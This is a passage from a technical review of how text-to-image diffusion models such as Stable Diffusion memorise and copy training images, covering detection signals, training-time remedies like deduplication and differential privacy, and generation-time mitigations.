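With $a=1$, a prompt that halves the variance gives a squared gap of 0.5, and one that cuts it to a hundredth of its original value gives 98. So a large gap can indicate that the prompt has created a sharp peak. But if the prompt also moves the centre by $m$, the squared gap grows by $a^2m^2$, whether or not the peak is sharp. A prompt could therefore have a large gap because it describes something far from the average picture, which might account for some of the false alarms.

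Using the Hessian to give more weight to the sharpest directions improved the detection of memorised prompts. With four pictures and a single step, the share recognised rose from 94.4% to 98.2% for v1.4, but only from 87.6% to 89.5% for v2.0.

### The direction of the gap

A test that measures only the size of the gap ignores its direction. Near the end of generation, a latent that is becoming a copy is already close to the training image, so the prompt should push it in the same direction as the prediction without the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions and adds the agreement in direction to the test. With one picture per prompt, the combined test recognised 93.5% of memorised prompts for v1.4 and 79.1% for v2.0, about four and five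 percentage points more, respectively, than the size of the gap alone in the same comparison.

That is only indirect support for Asthana and Belagiannis's theory, which is about latents close to a training image. To save time, they don't run the generation. They give the network pure noise and set its noise-level input to almost zero.

Joo and colleagues tested more directly whether the size or the direction of the gap matters for copying. They used a method that reduces copying by changing how the model distributes attention over the prompt, which alters both. At each step they computed the gap with and without the change in attention, then combined the size of one with the direction of the other.

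| Direction of the gap | Size of the gap | Average SSCD score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.547 |
| Original | Changed | 0.499 |
| Changed | Original | 0.343 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.346 |

Changing the direction alone had the full effect, while changing the size alone did little. For this method at least, copying depends on the direction in which the prompt pushes the latent, and the size of the gap is mostly a symptom of copying.

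### Which tokens receive the attention

The prompt can influence the latent only through the cross-attention layers. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li et al., 2024) measured how these layers divide attention between tokens in Stable Diffusion v1.4. With ordinary prompts, the start token receives more than 80% of the attention at every step, although its vector contains no information about the prompt's words. A small share of attention is evidently enough to convey what the prompt asks for, especially late in generation, when the picture only needs cleaning up.

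With memorised prompts, the start token receives little attention. Most of it goes to a few trigger tokens, which may be words of the prompt, the end token or padding, and it stays there until the last step. Ren and colleagues summarise the distribution by its entropy:

$$E_t=-\sum_{i}\bar{a}_i\log\bar{a}_i$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average share of attention on token $i$. With three tokens, shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 have an entropy of 1.05. Late in generation, memorised prompts have the higher entropy, although their attention is fixed on a few tokens, because ordinary prompts concentrate even more heavily on the start token. At the first step the order is reversed, since the model still draws on many words of an ordinary prompt.

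The model relies on different tokens for different kinds of copy. When a prompt reproduces the image it was paired with in training, more attention goes to the end token and the padding, which reflect the whole caption. When it reproduces a template or an image that had a different caption, more attention goes to individual words. This makes sense for templates, because their captions share a fixed phrase and differ in the rest.

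Attention entropy is much worse than the prediction gap at detecting copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, attention entropy measured at the first step detected about 12% of memorised prompts for v1.4 and none for v2.0. Attention does differ on average between memorised and other prompts, but it varies too much from prompt to prompt to identify individual cases.

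### The repeated end token

Attention shows which parts of the text embedding the model attends to, but not what would happen if they were missing. Kim and No tested this by setting some vectors to zero and replacing others in the text embeddings of their 458 memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used SSCD to compare each resulting picture with the one from the original embedding.

| Change to the text embedding | SSCD similarity to the original picture |
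|---|---|
| End token set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with the end token's vector | 0.85 |
| Words and end token replaced with the average padding vector | 0.50 |
| Words and padding replaced with the end token's vector | 0.49 |
| Words set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| End token and padding set to zero | 0.04 |

Removing the padding stops the model from copying, even when every word of the prompt remains. Removing the end token has almost no effect, because the padding contains dozens of near-copies of it. Kim and No conclude that copying in v1.4 depends mainly on the repetition of the end token's vector, the only vector that CLIP's training optimises directly.

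Replacing a trigger word in the prompt changes the text encoder's output vectors at that word's position and at all later positions, including those of the end token and padding. This explains how rewriting one or two words can stop a copy, while deleting only the vectors at those words' positions has a smaller effect.

Kim and No go further and say that the word vectors contribute minimally, but their figures support only a weaker claim. They count scores near 0.5 as close to the original picture, but Kowalczuk and colleagues found that pictures with such scores can differ clearly from their targets. Zero vectors are also a harsh test, since they were absent from the model's training and it may respond badly to them for reasons unrelated to copying. Better evidence comes from a gentler experiment, in which filling the padding with exclamation marks instead of end tokens lowered the average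 SSCD score to 0.14.

The repeated end token can't be the whole cause of memorisation, because every short prompt in v1.4 has the same padding and very few lead to copies. Kim and No point out that all known memorised prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, but most captions are short. Their experiments change only the finished model, so they show that the copied information passes through the padding, but not that a model trained with different padding would have memorised less.

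### A few attention heads

Lian and colleagues looked at the receiving end, the attention heads that read the text embedding. For each head they compared the attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, to the one without it, $A^u$:

$$S=1-\cos(A^c,A^u)$$

A score of 0 means that the prompt doesn't change the head's attention pattern. With memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers of v1.4 had much higher scores than the rest. With ordinary prompts the scores were more even, and in deeper layers the scores were similar for both kinds of prompt.

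They then weakened three heads in each of those four layers, step by step, until the heads were switched off. Weakening the three with the highest scores greatly reduced SSCD similarity to the training images. Weakening the three with the lowest scores had almost no effect, and weakening three at random had a moderate one, as one would expect, since three heads picked at random from a layer's eight will usually include at least one of the top three.

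The ablation shows that copying depends on these heads, but three out of eight is a large part of a layer. The heads were also chosen for how strongly the prompt affects them, so switching them off may weaken the prompt's influence in general, and without that influence the model won't copy either. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that switching the heads off entirely can harm other functions. Their actual method removes only the part of each head's output that the prompt adds.

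### Which explanations fit together?

The prediction gap, the mathematical account, the attraction basins and the sharp peaks all describe the same process. A memorised prompt produces a sharp peak by making one image far more probable than any other. This creates a large prediction gap, which guidance magnifies. The attraction basin is the set of latents from which denoising still ends at that image. None of these descriptions relies on a particular text encoder. Kim and colleagues also ran their measurements on Stable Diffusion v2.1, and the gap test works on v2.0.

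The findings about attention concern how the prompt enters the model. The attention heads bring in information from the end token and padding, so both findings can be true. Nobody has yet shown that the abnormal heads are the ones that attend to the padding. The studies disagree somewhat about location. Ren and colleagues found that, at the first step, the difference was clearest in layers 4 and 15 of 16, while Lian and colleagues found little difference after layer 4. They measured different things, so the disagreement may not be real.

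The findings conflict more sharply on the role of words. Ren and colleagues found that individual words attract much of the attention, whereas Kim and No found that word vectors matter little. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts. Kim and No studied prompts that reproduce one exact image, and for such copies Ren and colleagues also found a larger role for the end token and padding. Words may matter more for templates, which would help explain why Kim and No's mitigation worked less well on Webster's full list, where many of the prompts produce templates.

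Only the explanation based on repeated end tokens depends on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1. This explanation and the removal of near-duplicates are rival reasons why Stable Diffusion 2 makes so few exact copies, but repeated end tokens can't explain copying in models with other encoders. DeepFloyd IF uses the language model T5 instead of CLIP. When Joo and colleagues gave it 48 template prompts with three seeds each, 56 of the 144 pictures matched a template. Their change to the attention, with settings chosen for Stable Diffusion, reduced this to 29. Cross-attention therefore matters for copying in both families, even though only Stable Diffusion repeats CLIP's end token. Copying can also happen without text, since small models copy CIFAR-10 photographs without any prompt.

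## What can be done before and during training?

Developers can address two causes of memorisation before training starts by removing repeated images and varying captions. They can also change the training itself so that the model learns less about any single image. Removing repeated images is the remedy that OpenAI and Stability AI describe in their own documents.

### Finding near-duplicates among billions of images

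Identical files are easy to find, because a program can compare their short fingerprints. Webster notes that about 500 million images in the English part of LAION-5B exactly duplicate another file. Near-duplicates are harder to find, because saving a picture again at a different size or quality changes the whole file. The usual method is to compare embeddings such as CLIP's image vectors, as Carlini and colleagues did in their search.

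Comparing every pair of images in a collection of hundreds of millions would take too long. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a shortcut. OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and compared only those in the same cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this would cut the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. In a test on part of the data, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. OpenAI then clustered the data in five different ways and compared images that shared a cluster in any of them, which raised the figure to 97%. If the five clusterings had missed pairs independently, together they would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs are evidently split repeatedly.

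The search doesn't need a large company's computers. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, searched two billion images in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory. They compressed each CLIP embedding from 1,024 numbers to 128, and then to a code of a few bytes. The compression shifts every embedding slightly, so even an image's distance $d(x,x)$ to its own code isn't zero. A duplicate $y$ usually gets the same code, so its distance should be almost the same. They therefore counted $y$ as a duplicate of $x$ if

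$$\frac{|d(x,x)-d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)} < 0.01$$

If an image is 0.500 from its own code, a neighbour at 0.503 counts as a duplicate and one at 0.520 does not.

The search flagged roughly 700 million images, about a third of the collection. When the team checked a sample against the uncompressed embeddings, 91% were near-duplicates. Deleting all the flagged images would therefore remove some 60 million that are not near-duplicates, and the team expects that the search also missed some near-duplicates.

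### What deduplication achieves

Duplicate training images can cause a great deal of copying. *From Modes to Memories* describes a model trained on CIFAR-10 with extra copies of 64 images. A third of its outputs (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of one of those 64.

But removing duplicates reduces only the copying that duplicates cause. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it lowered the number of copied images by only 23%.

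Removing duplicates had a larger effect when OpenAI tried it on images from the internet. Before removing them, OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 training captions with an early model and found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI then removed the duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and trained a new model. The new model produced no copies from the same number of captions, even when OpenAI compared each picture with the whole training set. Human evaluators slightly preferred it to a model trained on the full data.

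A result of zero in 50,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 17,000. OpenAI also checked only one picture per caption, which would usually miss an image that the model copies with one seed in a hundred. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data is private.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how Stability AI used SSCD to search for duplicates in 16,000 clusters of training images for Stable Diffusion 3. To measure the benefit of removing duplicates, the developers trained two small test models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They removed only exact duplicates from the first model's training data, and also removed near-duplicates from the second's, using an SSCD cut-off of 0.5. When they ran Carlini and colleagues' search on both models, they found a fifth as many suspected copies in the second. They did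 not repeat this comparison on Stable Diffusion 3 itself.

### What gets through

Shop images made from the same template often remain after deduplication, as they did in Stable Diffusion 2's training data, because the part that changes keeps them from counting as near-duplicates. A looser similarity cut-off catches more of them.

OpenAI's search, for example, removed pictures of the same clock showing different times, which are effectively templates. OpenAI had worried that the model needed such pictures to learn to tell the times apart. Webster suggests searching for images with similar meaning, and cites earlier work that removed about half of a 400-million-image collection without making CLIP worse. But CLIP only has to match pictures with text, so removing that many images might harm an image generator more.

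If the cut-off is too loose, it also removes different photographs of the same thing. Somepalli and colleagues advise checking some groups by hand, because repeated pictures of the Eiffel Tower or a famous painting may be acceptable.

The search can also miss crops because an embedding describes a whole picture. A close-up of one corner may have an embedding far from that of the original photograph. The same face or sofa can then appear in many training images that the search does not link.

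Deduplication doesn't help with an image that appears only once in the training data, such as the three unusual pictures that Imagen reproduced. It is also of little use for medical scans, because scans of different patients look so alike that a search can't tell duplicates from ordinary images, as Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out in *MemControl*.

### Varying the captions

In their fine-tuning experiments on LAION images, Somepalli and colleagues also compared five ways of changing the captions. The most effective was to generate 20 extra captions for each image with captioning software and pick one at random each time the image was used in training. The table gives the SSCD score that only the top 5% of generated pictures exceeded. The second column shows results for training data in which some images, along with their captions, appeared five times as often as others.

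| Change to the captions | SSCD, no repeats | SSCD, some repeats | FID, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 | 18.72 |
| 20 extra captions per image | 0.420 | 0.470 | 16.63 |
| Random noise added to the text embedding | 0.560 | 0.598 | 20.63 |
| Whole caption sometimes replaced with random words | 0.565 | 0.580 | 15.98 |
| Random words occasionally swapped in or added | 0.638 | 0.669 | 17.16 |
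| A word from the caption repeated | 0.614 | 0.644 | 16.73 |

Putting random words into captions did not reduce copying in this test, probably because it was done too rarely. Each caption had two separate 10% chances of being changed, so the model saw the original wording about 81% of the time. Replacing the whole caption 40% of the time worked better. Repeating a word changed most captions but hardly reduced copying, so a caption seems to still lead the model to the memorised image after a small edit.

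Only the noise reduced image quality, raising the FID by about two points. Using 20 captions improved the FID. A model can get a good FID by copying, since the measure compares outputs with the training data, but here copying fell as the FID improved. None of the methods much changed how well the pictures matched their prompts.

The main drawback of extra captions is the work of writing them. At 20 per image, the 160 million images behind Stable Diffusion v1.4 would need 3.2 billion captions. To reduce this work, Somepalli and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates with a loose cut-off, keeping the matched images and rewriting only their captions. An image wrongly matched would then get a new caption instead of being removed. This experiment doesn't show how well the method works in full-scale training, because the fine-tuned model saw each image about 160 times.

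### Skipping images the model already knows

Developers can also detect memorisation during training. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes measuring the gap between the model's predictions with and without the caption for each training image. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the training program leaves the image out of that step. The method doesn't need a list of duplicates, and in principle it also works for an unusual image that appears only once.

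The researchers tested it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 120,000 LAION images plus 200 others, each repeated 200 times. The extra prediction without the caption lengthened training from about 9 hours to 10. A lower threshold prevented more copying but made pictures match their prompts less well. At a given level of copying, pictures matched their prompts better with this method than with random words added to the captions.

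The gap becomes large only after the model has begun to memorise an image, so this method can stop memorisation from getting worse but can't prevent it from starting. Templates may also fall below the threshold, because their gap is smaller than that of exact copies.

### Differentially private training

None of these methods guarantees anything about a particular image. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one image can affect the trained model. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by a single image, and any set $S$ of possible results. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if

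$$P[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. The parameter $\delta$ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) say in *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* that $\delta$ should be far below one divided by the number of images.

Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph has a one-in-a-billion chance of generating it. With a budget of 5, adding the photograph to the training data can raise this to at most 148 in a billion, plus $\delta$. With a budget of 50, the maximum increase is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the guarantee to limit the chance at all.

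The privacy guarantee covers a single entry in the dataset. If a picture appears 300 times, the factor applies 300 times, so a privacy budget of 1 becomes 300. Private training therefore still needs deduplication.

The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step it computes a gradient $g_i$ for every image in the batch, which is the change to the weights that the image calls for. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise $Z$:

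$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+Z\right]$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $C$, the limit on gradient length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, which restricts how much an unusual image can influence the weights. The noise then hides the remaining influence. But every weight receives noise, and in a network with hundreds of millions of weights, the noise can also obscure what the images have in common.

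In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their CIFAR-10 models, and training failed every time, even with privacy budgets of 50 or more. Either clipping the gradients or adding noise was enough on its own to make training fail.

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) reports a much better result. Its model was trained on ImageNet without differential privacy, then fine-tuned with it on CIFAR-10, and reached an FID of 9.8. An earlier private model trained from scratch had scored 97.7, and its pictures showed no clear CIFAR-10 subjects.

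Public pre-training isn't a reliable fix, though. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private methods and found that public pre-training helps most when the public images resemble the private ones, and sometimes doesn't help at all. It also found that researchers often chose their best classifier by its score on the private test images, which breaks the privacy guarantee and makes the synthetic images look more useful than they are. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), DP-SGD is still the main way to train private diffusion models. One refinement averages each image's gradient over several random noise samples to give a steadier signal.

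Two recent methods improve image quality by limiting what the private training has to learn, but they divide the image in opposite ways. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats a blurred version of every image as public and protects only the detail. On three million bedroom photographs with a privacy budget of 0.5, protecting the whole image caused severe colour distortion, while protecting only the detail gave sharp bedrooms with an FID of about 43, compared with 26.5 without privacy. Since the blurred layout is unprotected, the method wouldn't stop a model from copying the arrangement of a room.

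Bayrooti and colleagues instead train privately on the coarse structure of each image and let public models fill in the detail. The private details never enter the training, so the guarantee covers the whole image, although it assumes that the captions are public. They report better pictures of everyday scenes and celebrity faces than other leading private methods produce. The approach depends on fine detail being much the same in all kinds of images, which is doubtful for medical scans.

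Private training has therefore become more practical for fine-tuning, although Bayrooti and colleagues write that the standard version still often degrades images severely. It is not yet a remedy for a model like Stable Diffusion, because the successes in fine-tuning rely on public data that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. For a model trained on the web, that data would include the photographs and artworks people worry about.

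### Ambient Diffusion

Ambient Diffusion reduces memorisation by hiding the clean images during part of training. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, use it only at high noise levels, where a model determines a picture's layout. At low noise levels they train on clean images as usual, so the model can still learn sharp detail.

One method adds noise to each image once, before training, and saves the result. If a pixel of 0.5 becomes −0.2, the network trains on still noisier versions of −0.2 at every higher noise level, and never on the original value. The noise must stay fixed, because a network trained with new noise on the image each time could average the noise away and recover the original.

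Let $\sigma_n$ be the noise in the saved image $x_n$, and $\sigma_t$ the higher noise in the training input $x_t$. The network $h$ still guesses a clean image, but the loss compares that guess with the saved one:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\sigma_t^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_t^2\sqrt{1-\sigma_n^2}}\,h(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_t^2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\sigma_t^2}{1-\sigma_n^2}}\,x_t-x_n\right\rVert^2$$

The first two terms convert the guess into a prediction of $x_n$. With unlimited data, training this way has the same solution as ordinary training. With a small dataset, the network can at worst memorise the noisy images, which don't contain enough information to restore the originals.

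Shah and colleagues trained models without prompts on small sets of portraits and tuned $\sigma_n$ to keep image quality about the same. They counted a picture as a copy if a general image-matching network scored its similarity to a training image above 0.9.

| Training images | Copies, ordinary training | Copies, Ambient Diffusion | FID, ordinary training | FID, Ambient Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
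| 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |

Training only on noisy images prevented more copying with 300 portraits (10.6% copies), but image quality fell, with the FID rising to 27.92. The combined method avoided that loss of quality, but its benefit almost disappeared at 3,000 images, where ordinary training already copied little.

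Ambient Diffusion also does little to reduce copying when the training images have captions. When Shah and colleagues used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the average similarity to the training data fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. Combining it with noise on the text embedding lowered the similarity from 0.319, with the noise alone, to 0.308, but made the FID slightly worse. The method is therefore most useful for small datasets without captions, and Shah and colleagues state that it offers no privacy guarantee.

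### Changing fewer weights

Hospitals and other owners of small datasets usually fine-tune an existing model. They can limit memorisation by freezing most of its weights, which leaves less room to store individual images. For example, Gu and colleagues' small LoRA made no copies.

Dutt and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 110,000 chest X-rays and their reports. They counted copies using Carlini and colleagues' search for repeated outputs.

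| What the fine-tuning changes | Images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 323.78 |
| Whole denoiser | 356 | 35.79 |
| Whole denoiser, skipping images with a large gap | 298 | 25.43 |
| Attention layers only | 358 | 40.28 |
| SV-DIFF | 63 | 12.77 |
| MemControl | 28 | 11.93 |
| MemControl, skipping images with a large gap | 16 | 11.31 |

SV-DIFF adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, a small set of numbers that control how strongly each matrix acts in different directions. It prevented far more copying than skipping images did. Training only the attention layers didn't help at all, so it matters which weights are trained.

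MemControl, Dutt and colleagues' own method, searches for the best combination of layers to fine-tune. For each combination it tries, it fine-tunes a model on a small sample that includes 100 heavily repeated images, then scores the result on picture quality and the prediction gap. The selected combination changed 0.019% of the denoiser's weights and also produced the best pictures.

The search takes a lot of computation because every trial requires another round of fine-tuning. Dutt and colleagues therefore took the combination they had found for X-rays and tried it on Imagenette's everyday photographs. They extracted 108 images, compared with 226 when they trained the whole denoiser. The count was already 105 for the original model, before any fine-tuning, so the restricted training added almost nothing. However, even the 16 X-rays extracted in the best case could be a serious breach of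 patients' privacy.

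## What can be done while an image is being generated?

A company running a trained model can alter the prompt, guidance, starting noise, latent or attention for each image without changing the model's weights. These methods prevent many copies of known images, but the generated images usually follow the prompt less closely.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest method, from Somepalli and colleagues, is to insert a few random tokens into the prompt. Joo and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with Webster's 500 prompts. One random token lowered the average SSCD score only from 0.54 to 0.48. Six tokens lowered it to 0.27, but the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Random words can also add things to the picture that the user didn't ask for.

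Gradient adjustment changes the text embedding instead of the prompt's words. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes it to shrink the gap between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. Before generation starts, a program measures the gap at the first step. It calculates how each number in the embedding affects the gap, changes the numbers slightly to reduce it, and measures again. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the gap reaches a chosen target. The model then generates the image from the adjusted embedding. Reducing the gap at the first step also reduces it at later ones.

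A lower target prevents more copying but moves the embedding further from what the user wrote. In the tests by Joo and colleagues, a target of 6 gave an SSCD score of 0.31 and a CLIP score of 0.27, while a target of 3 gave 0.13 and 0.24.

The same calculation identifies trigger tokens, because the gap depends most on their vectors. A service could show these tokens to the user and suggest a different wording. In the examples given in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, changing the two highest-scoring tokens greatly reduced copying, but changing lower-scoring ones did not, even when the change removed an artist's name.

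Kim and No change the padding by setting the tokenizer, the program that splits the prompt into tokens, to fill empty positions with exclamation marks instead of end tokens. They also replace the one remaining end token's vector with zeros. Nothing needs optimising, so generation takes no longer than usual. Another version keeps the normal padding but sets 70% of its vectors to zero, starting next to the end token. On their 458 prompts that produce exact copies, the two versions lowered the SSCD score to 0.08 and 0.10, and different seeds gave different pictures again. The switch to exclamation marks is specific to Stable Diffusion 1, since v2.1 already uses them as padding.

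### Changing the guidance

Jain and colleagues prevent some copies by leaving guidance off until the latent has left the attraction basin of the training image. To get it out sooner, they also tried reversing the guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-w_o\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr)$$

If the model predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, reversed guidance at a strength of 3 gives 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1. The sampler uses reversed guidance until the gap between the two predictions drops, then switches to ordinary guidance.

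The drawback of reversed guidance is that it pushes the latent away from the prompt in the early steps, when the layout of the picture settles. In the tests by Joo and colleagues, it lowered the SSCD score to between 0.17 and 0.24, but the CLIP score fell to between 0.22 and 0.24. Among the other methods with a similar level of copying, only random tokens produced pictures that matched their prompts as poorly.

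Joo and colleagues describe Anti-Memorization Guidance, another method from 2024, as combining corrections for duplicated images, duplicated captions and overly specific prompts. They did not test it themselves.

GUARD, which *You Don't Need All That Attention* introduced in 2026, pushes the latent away from the usual prediction and also gives it somewhere else to go. At each step the denoiser makes three predictions: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without the prompt, $\epsilon^-$ with the prompt as usual, and $\epsilon^+$ with the prompt but with weaker attention to certain tokens. The sampler combines them:

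$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\varnothing)-r\,(\epsilon^--\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

$s$ sets the strength of the attraction and $r$ that of the repulsion. Suppose the prediction is again 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and weakening the attention lowers the second figure to 0.22. Ordinary guidance at 7.5 gives 0.95. GUARD, with $s$ at 7.5 and $r$ at 1, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.25.

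At every step, the program finds the highest attention each token receives from any region of the image. It flags tokens more than $\tau$ standard deviations above the average and multiplies their raw attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. The researchers call the method surgical and give 3 as an example of $\tau$, but for exact copies they searched values between 0.1 and 0.3. A threshold that low flags tokens only slightly above average, so the method may weaken a large share of the prompt.

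Most of the benefit comes from weakening the attention. For exact copies in v1.4, this alone lowered the SSCD score from 0.875 to 0.109, and adding the repulsion lowered it to 0.079. Steering towards a paraphrase of the prompt instead gave worse results.

### Changing the noise or the latent

Some starting noise leads to a copy less readily, so a sampler can search for it and leave the prompt as it is. Lian and colleagues give the formula for one version. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the two noise predictions at the first step. The program computes $g$ for the starting noise $x_T$, moves the noise a short distance $\rho$ in the direction of $g$, and computes $g$ again. It then updates the noise:

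$$\tilde{x}_T=x_T-\gamma\left[g\!\left(x_T+\rho\,\frac{g(x_T)}{\lVert g(x_T)\rVert}\right)-g(x_T)\right]$$

The bracket measures how fast the prompt's effect grows near this noise, and the update moves the noise towards places where the effect grows more slowly. Another version adjusts the noise for each picture until the gap reaches a target, much as gradient adjustment does with the embedding. A related method, which came from the work on sharp probability peaks, looks for starting noise in a smoother region.

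*Broken Memories* proposes correcting the latent throughout generation. Its researchers ran the model on 50 ordinary prompts and recorded how far the latent moves at each step. If $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance, and $\delta_t$ is the latent's latest move, the program computes

$$s_t=\left|\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|$$

If the latent normally moves by 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a move of 16 scores 6. The program also checks the size of the clean prediction, and if both the move and the prediction are unusually large early on, it shrinks the prediction to its normal size. It does this only in the first steps for mild cases, but continues to the end for strong ones, where it also keeps the latent and its moves within their normal ranges.

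The researchers report that no image v1.4 then generated from Webster's prompts had an SSCD score above 0.5. They argue that methods applied only at the start often fail because the latent later drifts back towards the training image.

Their correction changes only sizes, whereas Joo and colleagues found that the direction of the prompt's push matters much more than its size. The two findings may still be compatible, because shrinking the clean prediction gives the starting noise more influence over the next latent, which can change the direction of later predictions.

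### Changing the attention

Ren and colleagues found that memorised prompts draw attention away from the start token. To restore it, they multiply the start token's raw score by a number such as 1.25 and block attention to the end token and padding. If the start token scores 4 and two words score 3 each, the start token gets 58% of the attention. Multiplying its score by 1.25 raises it to 5 and increases its share to 79%. This reduces the influence of every word, including those unrelated to the copying.

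Lian and colleagues limit the change to a few attention heads. At the first step they pick the heads in the first four cross-attention layers whose attention pattern the prompt changes most, three per layer in v1.4 and four in v2.0. For each of these heads, let $H^c$ be the output with the prompt and $H^u$ the output without it, so that $R=H^c-H^u$ is the direction in which the prompt moves the output. They remove the part of $H^c$ that lies along $R$:

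$$\tilde{H}^c=H^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) with the prompt and (1, 1) without it. Then $R$ is (2, 0), and at full strength ($\lambda=1$) the result is (0, 1). The second number is unchanged, but the first falls to 0, below the 1 that the head gives without a prompt. The method therefore removes 3 from the first number, although the prompt added only 2.

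On v1.4, this projection and switching the heads off both lowered the SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.16, and the CLIP score was only slightly higher with the projection (0.259 versus 0.248). The choice of layers makes more difference. Applying the projection to all 16 layers lowered the SSCD score to 0.07, but it also lowered the CLIP score to 0.17, at which point the picture has little to do with the prompt.

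Joo and colleagues smooth each image region's attention along the sequence of tokens with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights. This spreads the attention on each token to its neighbours. They then double the attention on the words and cut the attention on the padding to a tenth.

Doubling the attention on the words may not bring the copy back, because the word that triggered it can still have less weight than it did originally. Suppose one word in the middle of a long prompt has all of a region's attention, a weight of 1. The narrowest kernel used leaves about 0.4 on that word and moves about 0.24 to each neighbour and the rest to tokens further away. Doubling these weights gives the word 0.8 and each neighbour 0.48, so the prompt as a whole has twice its original weight but the triggering word has less. With this kernel, any multiplier below 1/0.4, or about 2.5, leaves the word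 below its original weight.

The useful part of the prompt survives only if neighbouring tokens carry similar information. Joo and colleagues prove that if smoothing weakens a feature shared by neighbouring tokens by no more than half, doubling restores at least its original strength. The proof covers a single attention calculation. On v1.4, they smooth only during the first 5 of 50 steps but continue doubling to the end. After step five, the trigger word's attention is no longer smoothed but is still doubled, so the method relies on the image having already moved away from the memorised one.

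The changed weights prevent most of the copying, and smoothing adds little. On 340 of Webster's prompts, the changed weights alone lowered the SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.205. Adding smoothing with a wide kernel raised it slightly, to 0.209, but improved the CLIP score from 0.260 to 0.269. The weaker padding probably accounts for most of the reduction in copying, which fits Kim and No's finding that copied information passes through the padding. Doubling the words helps the picture match the prompt. For a prompt asking for a blue guitar on a pillow, the model drew a brown guitar on a blue pillow without the doubling and a blue guitar with it.

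### What a suppressed copy costs

The prompt describes the image to be drawn and also triggers the copying. A method that weakens the prompt's entire influence therefore reduces copying but also makes the image match the prompt less closely. Every method has a setting that controls its strength, so a fair comparison has to measure both effects together.

Joo and colleagues did this for six methods on v1.4, generating ten pictures for each of Webster's 500 prompts. The table shows settings with similar amounts of copying. ImageReward is a network's estimate of how much people would like a picture, and higher is better.

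| Method | SSCD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.301 | −0.01 |
| Smoothing and reinforcement | 0.2265 | 0.273 | −0.24 |
| Starting-noise adjustment | 0.2265 | 0.265 | −0.35 |
| Reversed guidance | 0.240 | 0.241 | −0.66 |
| Gradient adjustment | 0.253 | 0.264 | −0.33 |
| Attention rescaling | 0.266 | 0.263 | −0.25 |
| Random tokens (six) | 0.273 | 0.241 | −0.55 |

Smoothing and starting-noise adjustment reach the same SSCD score, so their other scores are directly comparable. Smoothing lowers the CLIP score by 0.028, and the noise adjustment lowers it by 0.037, about a third more. The difference is real but modest. The same five researchers developed both methods, so they had less reason than usual to neglect either one.

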